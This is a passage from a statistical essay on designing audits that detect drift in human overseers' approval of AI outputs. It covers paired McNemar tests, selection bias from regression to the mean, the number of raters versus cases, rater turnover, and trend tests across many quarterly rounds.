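Pairing reduces the required sample by similar amounts in comparisons of AI models. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals and found a ratio of about 4 overall, ranging from 2.3 to 14.7 across benchmarks. Compressed models mostly give the same answers as their originals, and human raters may be less consistent.

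Singh also found that the number of questions needed depends on how often the answers change rather than how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions for the same precision, because compression typically switched 4.8% of its answers between correct and incorrect, compared with 14% for MMLU. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An auditor therefore needs to keep every individual verdict, because two approval rates don't show how many verdicts changed and so aren't enough to run McNemar's test.

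Treating repeated verdicts as unrelated loses the benefit of pairing. With 630 pairs and a true shift of 5 percentage points, an ordinary comparison of two percentages would have about 40% power, against 80% for McNemar's test. An error in planning the sample size can reduce power similarly. In one of Kotawala's examples, the correct number of pairs is 1,028, but a shortcut that counts the variance of only one of the two sets of answers gives 515. An auditor who used the shortcut would have about 50% power while believing it was 80%.

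### One-sided tests and graded ratings

If only one direction matters, the auditor can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula. At a 20% flip rate, detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 490 verdicts instead of 630, and detecting a 2-point shift takes about 3,100 instead of 3,900, roughly a fifth fewer in each case.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to check whether changes that make a language model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate. The test detected an average loss of only 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A one-sided test suits that purpose because the engineers only need to be warned of losses. The choice is harder for overseers. An auditor may worry mainly about growing leniency, but overseers who become stricter could train a model to refuse reasonable requests, and a one-sided test for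 leniency would miss that. The auditor also has to choose the direction beforehand, because choosing it after seeing which way the flips went raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

Graded ratings can save more. Kotawala's formula for them has the same form, with the variance of the changes in rating in place of the flip rate:

*n ≈ 7.85 × (variance of changes) / (shift)²*

In the Duke University study of AI-generated research ideas, the published range for the unchanged idea implies that individual rating changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Detecting an average shift of half a point would take about 160 repeated ratings, but the study had 63.

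A yes-or-no verdict discards information, because a rater can become slightly more favourable to an output without switching from rejecting it to approving it. Suppose a rater's score for a case varies between occasions along a bell curve, and the rater approves the case whenever the score is above a fixed threshold. Detecting the same change then takes about 1.6 times as many repetitions with verdicts as with scores, even for cases whose average score is exactly at the threshold. For cases the rater approves 90% of the time, it takes almost three times as many.

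However, raters can change how they use a scale without changing what they would approve. For example, they might stop giving tens. If overseers normally make yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can ask for both a verdict and a rating, and decide in advance which will be the main test.

### Which cases reveal the most?

A slight change in standards affects verdicts on borderline cases most, but those verdicts also flip most often by chance. Whether these cases are worth including depends on which effect is larger.

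A logistic model, common in educational testing, makes this precise. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the US testing organisation ETS, use it to simulate people who score exam answers. In a version with two possible scores, the chance of the higher score is:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7a(q − b)))*

Here q is the quality of the answer, b is the rater's strictness, and a is how sharply the scores depend on quality. When a rater becomes more lenient, b falls and the exponent changes by the same amount for every case. Call that amount δ. If δ is small, the chance of approval rises by δ × p(1 − p), which is the net shift for that case. The flip rate is 2p(1 − p), as before. The ratio of signal to noise in one repeated verdict is the net shift divided by the square root of the flip rate:

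*δ p(1 − p) / √(2p(1 − p)) = δ √(p(1 − p)/2)*

This is largest when p is 50%, so borderline cases are the most informative despite their noise. The table shows approximate figures for a change of standard that moves cases at 50% by 5 percentage points (δ = 0.2). The figures are symmetric around 50%, so a case with a 20% chance of approval behaves like one with an 80% chance.

| Chance of approval | Flip rate | Net shift | Repeated verdicts needed |
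|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |
| 80% | 32% | 3.2 points | 2,500 |
| 90% | 18% | 1.8 points | 4,400 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.95 points | 8,300 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.2 points | 40,000 |

Here the raters' standards change by the same amount in every row, and this barely affects the verdicts on cases with a low flip rate. The earlier table made low flip rates seem preferable because it kept the net shift the same in every column.

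Dropping inconsistent cases, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, would therefore reduce noise in an audit but increase the number of verdicts it needs. Suppose that half of an audit's cases have a 50% chance of approval and half have a 95% chance. Detecting the change in the table would take about 2,600 repeated verdicts with the full set and 8,300 without the borderline half.

Including clear-cut cases takes judging time but does not weaken the test. In this model, each case's net shift is proportional to its variance, so it is best to count every flip equally, as McNemar's test already does. Some clear-cut cases also guard against the possibility that raters completely change their minds about one kind of output they used to reject, which the model does not allow for.

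A set with many borderline cases exaggerates the effect on everyday work. If overseers mostly see outputs they would approve 95% of the time, a 5-point shift in the most borderline cases corresponds to only about a 1-point shift in their daily verdicts. An auditor who reports the larger figure should say which cases it refers to.

### The trap of selecting by first verdict

To find borderline cases, or enough rejected ones, an auditor may be tempted to choose from the baseline verdicts. This can produce a strong signal of drift when nobody has changed. Donoghue and Sgammato demonstrate the problem with three small tables, each of 100 exam answers that received a score of 1 or 2 and that raters later scored again. In all three, an answer has a 50% chance of either score the second time, whatever it received first. Only the selection differs:

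| First scores of the selected answers | Flips from 1 to 2 | Flips from 2 to 1 | Second scores | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 25 | 25 | 50 ones, 50 twos | 0 |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 5 | 45 | 50 ones, 50 twos | 6.83 |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 40 | 10 | 50 ones, 50 twos | −4.66 |

The t-statistic is the average difference between first and second scores divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction conventionally count as a signal. The difference here is the first score minus the second, so a positive value means that scores have fallen. The same scoring behaviour looks like no drift, a sharp turn towards strictness or a clear turn towards leniency, depending only on who got into the sample. (The printed table labels its rows as second scores. With those labels, all three samples would have the same mix of first scores and the scoring itself would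 differ, which contradicts the table's caption, so the rows must be first scores.)

The cause is regression to the mean. A first verdict depends partly on the case and partly on chance. Raters rejected some cases by chance and may approve them in the next round, so the approval rate among rejected cases rises. The rate among approved cases falls for the same reason. These changes cancel in a sample that represents the whole baseline, but if the sample contains too many rejected cases, the overall approval rate rises.

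Suppose raters approve 80% of cases and flip 20% of their verdicts, with equal numbers in each direction. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 100 of the 800 approvals (one in eight) and 100 of the 200 rejections (half) would flip. An auditor who selects 100 approvals and 100 rejections would therefore see about 50 flips towards acceptable and 12 or 13 towards unacceptable, a false shift of 19 percentage points. McNemar's test would almost certainly indicate drift. Even with 25 of each, it would do so about 70% of the time.

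Selecting cases by the majority verdict of many raters reduces the problem, because chance differences between raters partly average out. It does not help with a round shock. If news of an overdose made all the raters wary of medical answers during the baseline round, a set chosen for its rejected cases would contain too many medical answers, and their approval rate would recover once the news faded.

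Donoghue and Sgammato tested the problem by simulating sets of 50 to 1,000 answers under 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 repetitions of each. They varied the strictness of the scoring, how sharply scores depended on quality, the number of score categories and the way of selecting answers. In the 3,150 combinations with no real change, the ordinary paired t-test kept its false-alarm rate under control when the selected answers had the same mix of scores as the whole baseline. When the selection had equal numbers from each score category, the rate was far too high, except where the baseline scores were already evenly balanced. An even mixture of the two selection methods gave rates in between.

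Switching to a measure that uses only the order of the scores did not remove the fault. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already found that selection can bias both kappa and the t-statistic upwards or downwards. A larger sample does not help either, because the false shift stays the same size while the standard error shrinks, which makes a false alarm more likely.

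There are good reasons to include extra cases from a rare category. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, uses a mixed selection partly to get enough examples to diagnose and correct problems with unusual scores. An AI auditor may want extra rejected outputs for the same reason.

### Judging the cases twice at baseline

As a remedy, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a second scoring within the baseline period. They take all the answers that first received a particular score and compare their second baseline scores with the scores that such answers receive in the later round. Both sets of scores come after the selection, so regression to the mean affects them equally. Any remaining difference must come from a change in scoring or from chance.

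In the example with an 80% approval rate, raters scoring the baseline a second time would approve about 87.5% of the cases they first approved and 50% of those they first rejected. If those rates were 90% and 56% in the later round, approval would have risen by 2.5 points among the first group and 6 points among the second. Weighting the groups by their shares of the full baseline, 80% and 20%, gives a net shift of 3.2 points.

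In the simulation, this weighted comparison had an average false-alarm rate of about 2% under every method of selection. It detected real changes 79% of the time on average. But the simulated changes were large. Even the smallest change in strictness would typically raise an approval rate from 50% to about 64%, so the study does not show that the comparison can detect shifts of 2 or 5 points.

An audit that keeps the same raters can use a simpler version. The raters judge a large pool of cases once, the auditor selects cases from the pool, and the raters judge the selected cases again. The auditor uses these second verdicts as the baseline for McNemar's test and ignores the first ones. The raters need enough time between the two judgments to forget their first answers. If they repeated 30% of their first verdicts from memory, 30% of the false shift would return, or about 6 of the 19 points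 in the example.

A cheaper option is to have people outside the audit judge the pool, then select the cases they disagree on. Many of these should be borderline for the raters too. Because random variation in the raters' own verdicts doesn't affect the selection, their first verdicts can serve as the baseline.

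## More cases or more raters

At a 20% flip rate, 4,000 independent pairs of verdicts are enough to detect a 2-point shift. The example audit has 4,000 pairs, but they are not independent because they come from only 20 raters and 200 cases. If one rater becomes stricter between rounds, the change affects all 200 of that rater's pairs, and adding cases does not average it out. A news story that makes one AI answer look more dangerous affects the 20 pairs for that case, and this effect remains even with more raters.

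### Why 4,000 pairs are worth about 900

Using the terms that remain when a rater repeats a case, the auditor can write the score for a repeated verdict (+1, −1 or 0) as a sum:

*change = average change + rater's own change + case's own change + residual*

The auditor wants to know the average change, which also includes any round shock. A rater's own change, with standard deviation a, is how much more that rater has shifted toward leniency across all cases than the average rater has. A case's own change, with standard deviation b, is how much more raters in general have shifted toward accepting that case than the average case. The residual, with variance e², covers chance flips and anything else specific to one rater and one case.

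Now take the mean over R raters and C cases. Each rater's own change appears in C of the scores, so judging more cases only repeats it. The mean still contains just R separate rater changes, and their average has a variance of a²/R. By the same reasoning, the cases contribute b²/C. Every pair of verdicts has its own residual, so the residuals contribute e²/(RC). If the three sources are independent, their variances add up:

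*variance of the mean change = a²/R + b²/C + e²/(RC)*

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for psychology experiments in which every participant responds to every item under two conditions. In an audit, the two conditions are the two rounds.

Suppose that a is 5 percentage points, b is 10 points and e² is 0.1875 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are invented, but they add up to a variance of 0.20 for a single repeated verdict, which matches a 20% flip rate. For the example audit, the formula gives:

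*0.0025/20 + 0.01/200 + 0.1875/4,000 ≈ 0.000125 + 0.000050 + 0.000047 = 0.000222*

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 1.5 points, and the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 times as large, or 4.2 points. If the pairs were independent, the minimum detectable shift would be 2.0 points. The audit is therefore about as precise as one with 900 independent pairs.

Although differences in how much individual raters change make up barely 1% of the variance of a single repeated verdict, they make up 56% of the variance of the mean, because the audit averages over 4,000 residuals but only 20 raters.

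An auditor who overlooks this will raise too many false alarms. Even if the average shift among overseers in general were zero, McNemar's test on all 4,000 pairs would signal drift about 35% of the time. Judd and colleagues describe the same mistake in psychology, where researchers often average over items and treat participants as the only source of variation. They suggest that this mistake causes many failed replications.

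### What extra cases and raters buy

The table shows the minimum detectable shift, in percentage points, for four designs. The last column allows for the difficulty of estimating the standard error from few raters.

| Raters | Cases | Pairs of verdicts | Normal threshold | t threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
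| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The second and fourth designs need the same number of verdicts, but the one with 50 raters can detect a shift less than half as large. With five raters, the normal-threshold figure would not fall below 6.3 points, no matter how many cases were added.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, analyse this limit for experiments with samples of both participants and items. Adding participants usually raises power only to a maximum below 100%, which can be low if the sample of items is small. The same is true of adding items when the sample of participants is small. If overseers have shifted by 5 points, an audit with five raters has at most about 40% power, however many cases they judge.

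The t threshold matters because the auditor has to estimate a from the raters. Five raters may happen to change by similar amounts, which makes the estimated standard error too small. A t-test compensates by raising the threshold when the estimate is based on less information. With five raters and 200 cases, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6. In the example audit it is 2.04, so the correction makes little difference.

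Judd and colleagues give two rules of thumb for choosing whether to add cases or raters. Other things being equal, power increases more from enlarging the sample with the greater variation, and more from enlarging the smaller sample. Here the rules conflict, because the cases' changes vary more than the raters' but there are ten times as many cases. Under the formula, doubling the raters to 40 lowers the minimum detectable shift from 4.2 to 3.3 points, while doubling the cases to 400 lowers it to 3.7.

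If every rater judges every case and the total number of verdicts is fixed, the best ratio of cases to raters is b²/a², which is four to one with these values. But using 32 raters and 125 cases would only lower the smallest shift the example audit can detect from 4.2 to 4.0 points. Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 107 raters and 426 cases, or about 45,000 verdicts a round, compared with the 3,900 given by the simple formula for independent pairs.

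These figures depend heavily on a. With the flip rate unchanged, the smallest shift the example audit could detect would be 3.0 points if a were 2 points instead of 5, and 6.8 points if a were 10. Values of a from other fields may be a poor guide. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences in how strongly individual participants responded to the experimental condition made up less than 0.1% of the variance. An auditor who assumed that raters' standards change this uniformly would recruit too few raters.

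An auditor can estimate a after the second round by calculating each rater's average change. The variance of those averages should be about a² + e²/C. In the example audit, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, while the residuals alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.1. Subtracting the residual variance from the variance of the averages gives an estimate of a², and its square root is the estimate of a. With only 20 raters, this estimate is imprecise. If the true value is 5 points, 95% of estimates would fall between about 2.6 and 7.1, so it is sensible to plan for a higher value than the estimate.

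### Who and what is the claim about?

The formula treats the raters and cases as samples from larger groups, so it overstates the uncertainty if the auditor only wants to know about the raters and cases in the audit. Statisticians call a factor "fixed" when the data contain every member of interest and "random" when they contain a sample. Cases can be random in this sense even if the auditor keeps the same 200 in every round, because the auditor may still be using them as a sample.

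Each choice supports a different claim in the example audit:

| Raters | Cases | Minimum detectable shift | What a signal would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone of interest | All of interest | 1.9 points | These 20 raters now judge these 200 cases differently |
| Everyone of interest | Sample | 2.8 points | These 20 raters now judge cases of this kind differently |
| Sample | All of interest | 3.7 points | Overseers like these now judge these 200 cases differently |
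| Sample | Sample | 4.2 points | Overseers like these now judge cases of this kind differently |

If the audit includes every rater of interest, the raters' individual changes are part of the shift being measured rather than a source of error, so the term a²/R disappears. The same applies to the cases and b²/C. McNemar's test on all the pairs has a standard error close to the one in the first row, so it is a reasonable test of the narrowest claim. A measured shift of 2.5 points would be more than 3.5 standard errors in the first row but only 1.7 in the last. It would be strong evidence that these raters had changed on these cases, but weak evidence about overseers in general.

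If a small developer has only 20 people who approve its model's outputs, and all of them take part, it makes sense to treat them as the whole population. A developer that uses thousands of contractors and audits 20 of them has a sample. Between these extremes, the auditor can multiply the rater term by the share of overseers who are not in the audit. Auditing 20 out of 40 would halve the term and give a minimum detectable shift of about 3.5 points.

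Even when the audit includes every overseer, it measures their verdicts only in a particular week. Changes in each overseer's verdicts partly reflect passing moods, so a clear result for the whole group does not show that the change will last.

Cases are usually a sample, because overseers keep meeting new outputs. One exception would be a short list of requests that a developer has decided its model must always refuse, since the auditor may care only about those requests. Even when cases are a sample, results from hand-picked borderline cases apply to other cases that might be picked the same way, not to everyday work. Verdicts on cases of the same type may also shift together, and 200 cases would then provide less information than the formula assumes.

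An auditor who treats the cases as the whole population has no basis for saying that a shift would appear on another set. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new but comparable items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original. An auditor could have the raters judge a second set of cases at baseline and keep it in reserve, because cases chosen after an alarm would have no earlier verdicts to compare against. If a shift appears on the main set, having the raters judge the reserve set again can show whether the shift extends to cases they haven't been seeing every quarter.

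### Sharing out the cases

Different raters can judge different cases. Judd and colleagues show that, for a given number of responses per participant, giving each participant different items provides more power than giving everyone the same ones, because the experiment then covers many more items. They also describe a compromise in which each group of participants works on its own set of items.

In an audit, each rater would still repeat their own cases in every round. All four designs below use 4,000 pairs of verdicts:

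| Raters | Cases per rater | Cases in total | Raters per case | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 200 | 800 | 5 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 1 | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 50 | 400 | 10 | 2.8 points |

Giving every rater a separate set of cases helps only a little, because there are still just 20 raters. Spreading the same work over 80 people helps much more. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* similarly finds that adding people to a psychology experiment gives more power than having each person complete more trials.

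The formula leaves out two drawbacks of the last design. Someone has to recruit and train 60 more people, and 50 pairs of verdicts give little evidence about whether a particular rater has changed. The auditor should also assign raters to groups at random, because if the groups are existing teams in different offices, everyone in an office may change together. Judd and colleagues advise treating such ready-made groups as a sample themselves, and eight groups would be a small sample.

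These calculations assume that raters share the work equally. If one fast rater supplied a third of the verdicts and the other 19 shared the rest, the audit would average out individual raters' changes no better than one with seven raters doing equal shares.

### When raters leave

An audit that runs for years will lose some of its raters. Replacing them reduces power, because stable differences in leniency no longer cancel. If the later round uses all new raters, the rater term changes from a²/R to 2s²/R, where s is the standard deviation of raters' approval rates on the same cases.

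Suppose s is 10 points and two raters disagree on 30% of verdicts. Replacing all 20 raters would raise the minimum detectable shift from 4.2 to about 9.4 points. The audit would still have 4,000 verdicts in each round, but much of the apparent change could come from differences between the two groups of raters.

More often, only some of the raters leave. If five of the 20 are replaced, comparing the average verdicts of the two full groups gives a minimum detectable shift of about 5.9 points. Using only the 15 raters who took part in both rounds lowers this to 4.7, even though it discards a quarter of the data. A model that gives the new raters' verdicts an appropriately small weight can detect slightly smaller shifts.

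If a tenth of the raters leave every quarter, about 13 of the original 20 will remain after one year and nine after two. The minimum detectable shift from the original baseline then rises to 5.0 points after one year and 5.8 after two. An auditor who expects this could start with 30 raters to have about 20 a year later. New raters can judge the full set when they join, which gives them their own baseline for later rounds.

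Comparing only the raters who stay can be misleading if raters leave for reasons connected to changes in their standards. Suppose that 15 raters become 2 points more lenient and stay, while five become 6 points stricter and quit in frustration. The average change among the original 20 is zero, but the audit shows a 2-point shift towards acceptable. Judd and colleagues call the assumption that data go missing at random "highly dubious". Short exit interviews, or a final round of judging before people leave, would help the auditor check that assumption.

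Turnover can also change oversight without anyone changing their mind. If strict raters leave and lenient ones replace them, the panel will approve more AI outputs. Turnover can also hide a trend, as happened in *Reliability of AI Agents*, so the shift among returning raters is worth reporting separately from the difference between newcomers and leavers. The second figure will be imprecise. With five newcomers and five leavers, and the same assumptions as before, the difference would have to be about 18 points to be reliably detectable.

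### Why studies of AI evaluation disagree

People who design tests of AI models face a similar choice between more items and more ratings per item, and the published advice appears to conflict. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things and differ in whether extra ratings come from additional raters.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research article, reports that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than 10. It summarises *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), which simulated different ways of dividing a budget between items and raters. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the division suited the measure. Korn and Welty recommend adding items to check whether a model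 matches the majority vote, and adding raters to capture the range of human opinion.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) describes such a simulation. It generates human ratings for each item, then ratings from two imaginary models. Model A has exactly the same distribution of ratings as the humans, while model B's is slightly distorted. A statistical test then has to show that A is better.

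One of their measures is the absolute distance between a model's average rating of an item and the human average. With 1,000 items, this measure needed at least 25 raters per item to distinguish the models. Another measure, which counts how often each model came closer to the human average, benefited more from adding items than from adding raters.

Averages from a few raters measure distance poorly. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, the share among five raters will typically miss that figure by about 22 points, compared with 5 points among 100 raters. An absolute distance counts a miss in either direction as positive, so these errors do not cancel across items and can hide a small difference between the models. An audit's net shift keeps the direction of each flip, so chance flips in opposite directions cancel across cases, and the auditor doesn't need an accurate average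 for each case.

Homan and colleagues treat ratings of different items as independent, as if each person rated only one item, which they acknowledge is usually unrealistic. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) removes that assumption. It repeatedly draws new samples of ratings from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all rated for safety. One version keeps the same sampled raters across all the conversations, and the other draws raters separately for each conversation.

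With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for comparing the models by majority vote rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the simulation tracked who had rated what. In a second dataset, each group of raters had labelled its own batch of 20 comments. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed for the same comparison from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring raters' identities therefore makes a model evaluation look more precise than it is, much as treating 4,000 pairs as independent does in an audit.

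The best number of raters per item also rose on DICES, from 40 to 100, for two measures that compare distributions of ratings, but it stayed at 40 for the majority-vote measure. The figure of 100 is only approximate, because it was the largest number tested and the only values tested between 40 and 100 were 60 and 80. The budget for those two measures was 1,000 ratings, so using 100 raters per item left 10 conversations.

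Such a division would be a poor choice for an audit. With the values of a, b and e² used above, the smallest shift that 100 raters judging 10 cases could detect is almost 10 points. Sixteen raters judging 63 cases would supply about the same number of verdicts and could detect a shift as small as about 6.3 points.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item. They studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with six or seven translators for each language pair. They measured how likely a repeat of the study was to rank two translation systems in the same order when the first study had found a significant difference between them. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

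In that comparison, the same small pool of translators did the same amount of work either way, so adding a second rating per document changed the number of documents but not the number of people. Under those conditions, the audit formula also favors more cases. With 20 raters and 4,000 pairs, one rater for each of 4,000 cases works better than two raters for each of 2,000, though by less than a tenth of a point. In DICES, by contrast, everyone rated every item, so more ratings per item meant more people. Riley and colleagues do not test how much a larger pool would help, and they caution that their advice may not suit raters with less expertise.

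Another of their results applies more directly to repeated audits. Rankings became much more stable when the same translator judged every system's version of a document. For English-to-German translation, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with unrestricted assignment. Having the same rater judge a case in both rounds has a similar benefit.

The advice to collect many ratings per item applies again if the auditor wants to know whether raters split into camps on particular cases. Twenty raters give only a rough estimate of opinion on one case, since the measured approval rate has a standard error of about 11 points when the true rate is 50%. If only one rater saw each case, the auditor could not measure disagreement on individual cases.

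## Slow change over many rounds

The example audit can reliably detect a shift of 4.2 points between two rounds. Overseers who drift by half a point a quarter would take more than two years to move that far. By then the auditor would have eight or nine rounds of verdicts, and a test that uses all of them can have more power than one that compares only the first and last. The size of the gain depends on whether errors in different rounds are independent.

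### Gradual shifts in experiments

People's standards can shift when the mix of things they judge changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. For one group, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout, while for the other, the unethical share began to fall after the 96th proposal and reached about 4% by the 169th. By the end, the second group was rejecting more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than at the start, but the first group had not changed.

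The same thing happened when students judged whether faces were threatening or whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rare, students started calling purplish dots blue. They did so even when they knew from the researchers that blue dots would become rarer, or could win money for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer purplish dots blue.

If overseers behave like this, they could become stricter as AI models improve, because seriously bad outputs would become rare and borderline outputs that overseers used to approve would start to look bad. An audit might understate this effect, because its fixed cases bring back the old mix of good and bad outputs during the round. Mixing a few fixed cases into each day's ordinary work would avoid that.

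However, the direction of the shift is hard to predict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, participants again called more dots blue as blue became rare. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms. Overseers whose managers often overturn their rejections might therefore become more lenient, which is a reason to use a two-sided test.

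The effect also does not appear in every kind of judgment. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite experiments that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* combines 62 results on visual search, which includes tasks like finding weapons in X-rayed luggage, and finds that people's criteria shift roughly in proportion to the change in how common the targets are. A slow decline in bad outputs might therefore produce a slow, fairly steady drift in overseers' criteria.

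Working with an AI can also shift judgments gradually. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI that chose "more sad" about 65% of the time. Participants' first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the sixth, a rise of about 2 points a block. Another 50 people, who saw answers from other humans, showed no detectable trend.

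In a related experiment with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became steadily more accurate, so drift from AI exposure can be an improvement.

These shifts took place over a few hundred judgments, so they give little evidence of the rate to expect over years of work. Longer records exist in education. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) analyses two years of ratings of 458 middle-school teachers. A trend in such ratings can come from changes in the teaching as well as in the observers, a problem that fixed cases avoid. The Duke University study of research ideas did use an unchanged item, but only in two waves. As Zhang and colleagues point out, two waves cannot show whether standards settle, swing back and forth or keep moving.

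### Fitting a line through the rounds

Suppose that the panel's approval rate on the fixed cases follows a straight line, apart from some error in each round:

*approval rate in round t = starting level + β × t + error*

Here β is the drift per round. Assume for now that the errors in different rounds are independent and have the same standard deviation, s. The usual least-squares estimate of β is:

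*b = Σ (t − t̄) × (approval rate in round t) / Σ (t − t̄)²*

The symbol t̄ stands for the middle of the series, so the estimate gives most weight to the earliest and latest rounds. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the top line is s² × Σ (t − t̄)². Dividing by the square of the bottom line leaves a variance of s² / Σ (t − t̄)². For T equally spaced rounds, that sum equals T(T² − 1)/12, which gives the standard error of the slope:

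*standard error = s √(12 / (T(T² − 1)))*

With 10 rounds, for example, the distances from the middle run from −4.5 to 4.5 and their squares add up to 82.5.

In the example audit, the standard error of the difference between two rounds is about 1.5 points. If each round contributes equally, the sampling error of one round is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06 points. A round shock adds to this. Its size is unknown, but if its standard deviation is also 1.06 points, then s is √(1.06² + 1.06²), or about 1.5 points.

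After 10 rounds, the slope has a standard error of 0.165 points. A drift of 0.5 points a round is three times as large, and the test detects it 86% of the time. Power is only 73% with nine rounds, so at least 10 are needed to reach 80%.

This assumes that the auditor knows s. The auditor can estimate the sampling error from the differences between raters and between cases, but can estimate the round shock only from how far the rounds scatter around the line. Estimating s from that scatter requires a t-test with T − 2 degrees of freedom. With 10 rounds, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 and the power falls to about 75%. An eleventh round raises the power to about 87%. By then the audit would have lasted two and a half years, and the panel would have moved by 5 points.

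The table shows what the trend test can detect with 80% power as the audit continues, if s is known to be 1.5 points.

| Years since first round | Rounds | Standard error of slope | Smallest detectable drift per round | Total movement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 3.3 |

The smallest detectable rate of drift falls to about a sixth between the first year and the fourth, but the total movement needed for detection falls by less than half. A long audit can detect a very slow drift, but only after the panel's verdicts have shifted by 3 or 4 points.

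Detecting the half-point drift would take 13 rounds if only the first and last were compared, but 10 with the trend test, which also uses the rounds in between. A significant slope does not show that the change was steady, however. If the panel's verdicts jumped by 4.5 points between the fifth and sixth of 10 rounds, the fitted slope would average 0.68 points a round, compared with 0.5 if the same change had built up evenly.

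Ten rounds of the example audit produce 40,000 verdicts, and an auditor could fit a regression to all of them with the round number as a predictor. If the regression treated the verdicts on each case as independent apart from stable differences between raters and cases, it would put the error of one round's approval rate at about 0.5 points instead of 1.5. It would then signal a trend about half of the time even if there were no drift. Reducing each round to a single approval rate before fitting the line avoids this problem.

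Raters may also drift at different speeds. The models used by Levari and colleagues and by Glickman and Sharot allow for this by giving each participant a separate slope. If overseers' rates of drift had a standard deviation of 1 point a round, the average rate among 20 raters would typically differ from the average among all overseers by about 0.22 points, however many rounds the auditor ran. With that many raters, the power to detect an average drift of half a point a round among overseers in general could never rise much above 60%.

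### Round shocks and the size of the panel

Adding cases and raters reduces the sampling error but not the round shock. With shocks of 1.06 points, the minimum detectable shift between two rounds rises from 4.2 to 5.9 points, and even a panel of unlimited size could not bring it below 4.2.

The trend test has a similar limit. Doubling both the raters and the cases quadruples the judging but lowers s only from 1.5 to about 1.3 points, which saves one round out of 10. Even with no sampling error, the audit would need eight rounds to detect the half-point drift.

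If the raters judge a third of the cases in each month of the quarter, a news story that fades within a few weeks affects only one of the three batches. The shocks partly average out, and s falls to about 1.2 points with no extra judging. A written record of news events, interface changes and new instructions can also help explain an odd round, but an auditor who discards rounds after seeing the results can create or hide a trend.

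The size of the shocks is itself hard to measure. If the scatter around the line after 10 rounds gives an estimate of 1.5 points for s, the 95% range runs from about 1.0 to 2.9 points. That range includes 1.06, the value s would have with no round shocks.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Comparing each quarter with the last is almost useless for detecting slow drift. In the example, the panel moves 0.5 points between successive rounds, and the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points. The test gives a significant result about 6% of the time, and a quarter of those results point in the wrong direction. With no drift, it would give a significant result 5% of the time.

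Repeating the comparison between neighbouring rounds doesn't help. Over four years the auditor makes 16 of these comparisons, and should expect 0.9 alarms if the panel drifts by a total of 8 points and 0.8 if it doesn't drift at all.

A longer moving baseline is only slightly better. If the auditor compares each round with the average of the previous four, the expected difference is 1.25 points and the standard error is about 1.7. The test signals about 12% of the time, and this rate does not improve as the drift continues, because the baseline lags the panel by a constant amount.

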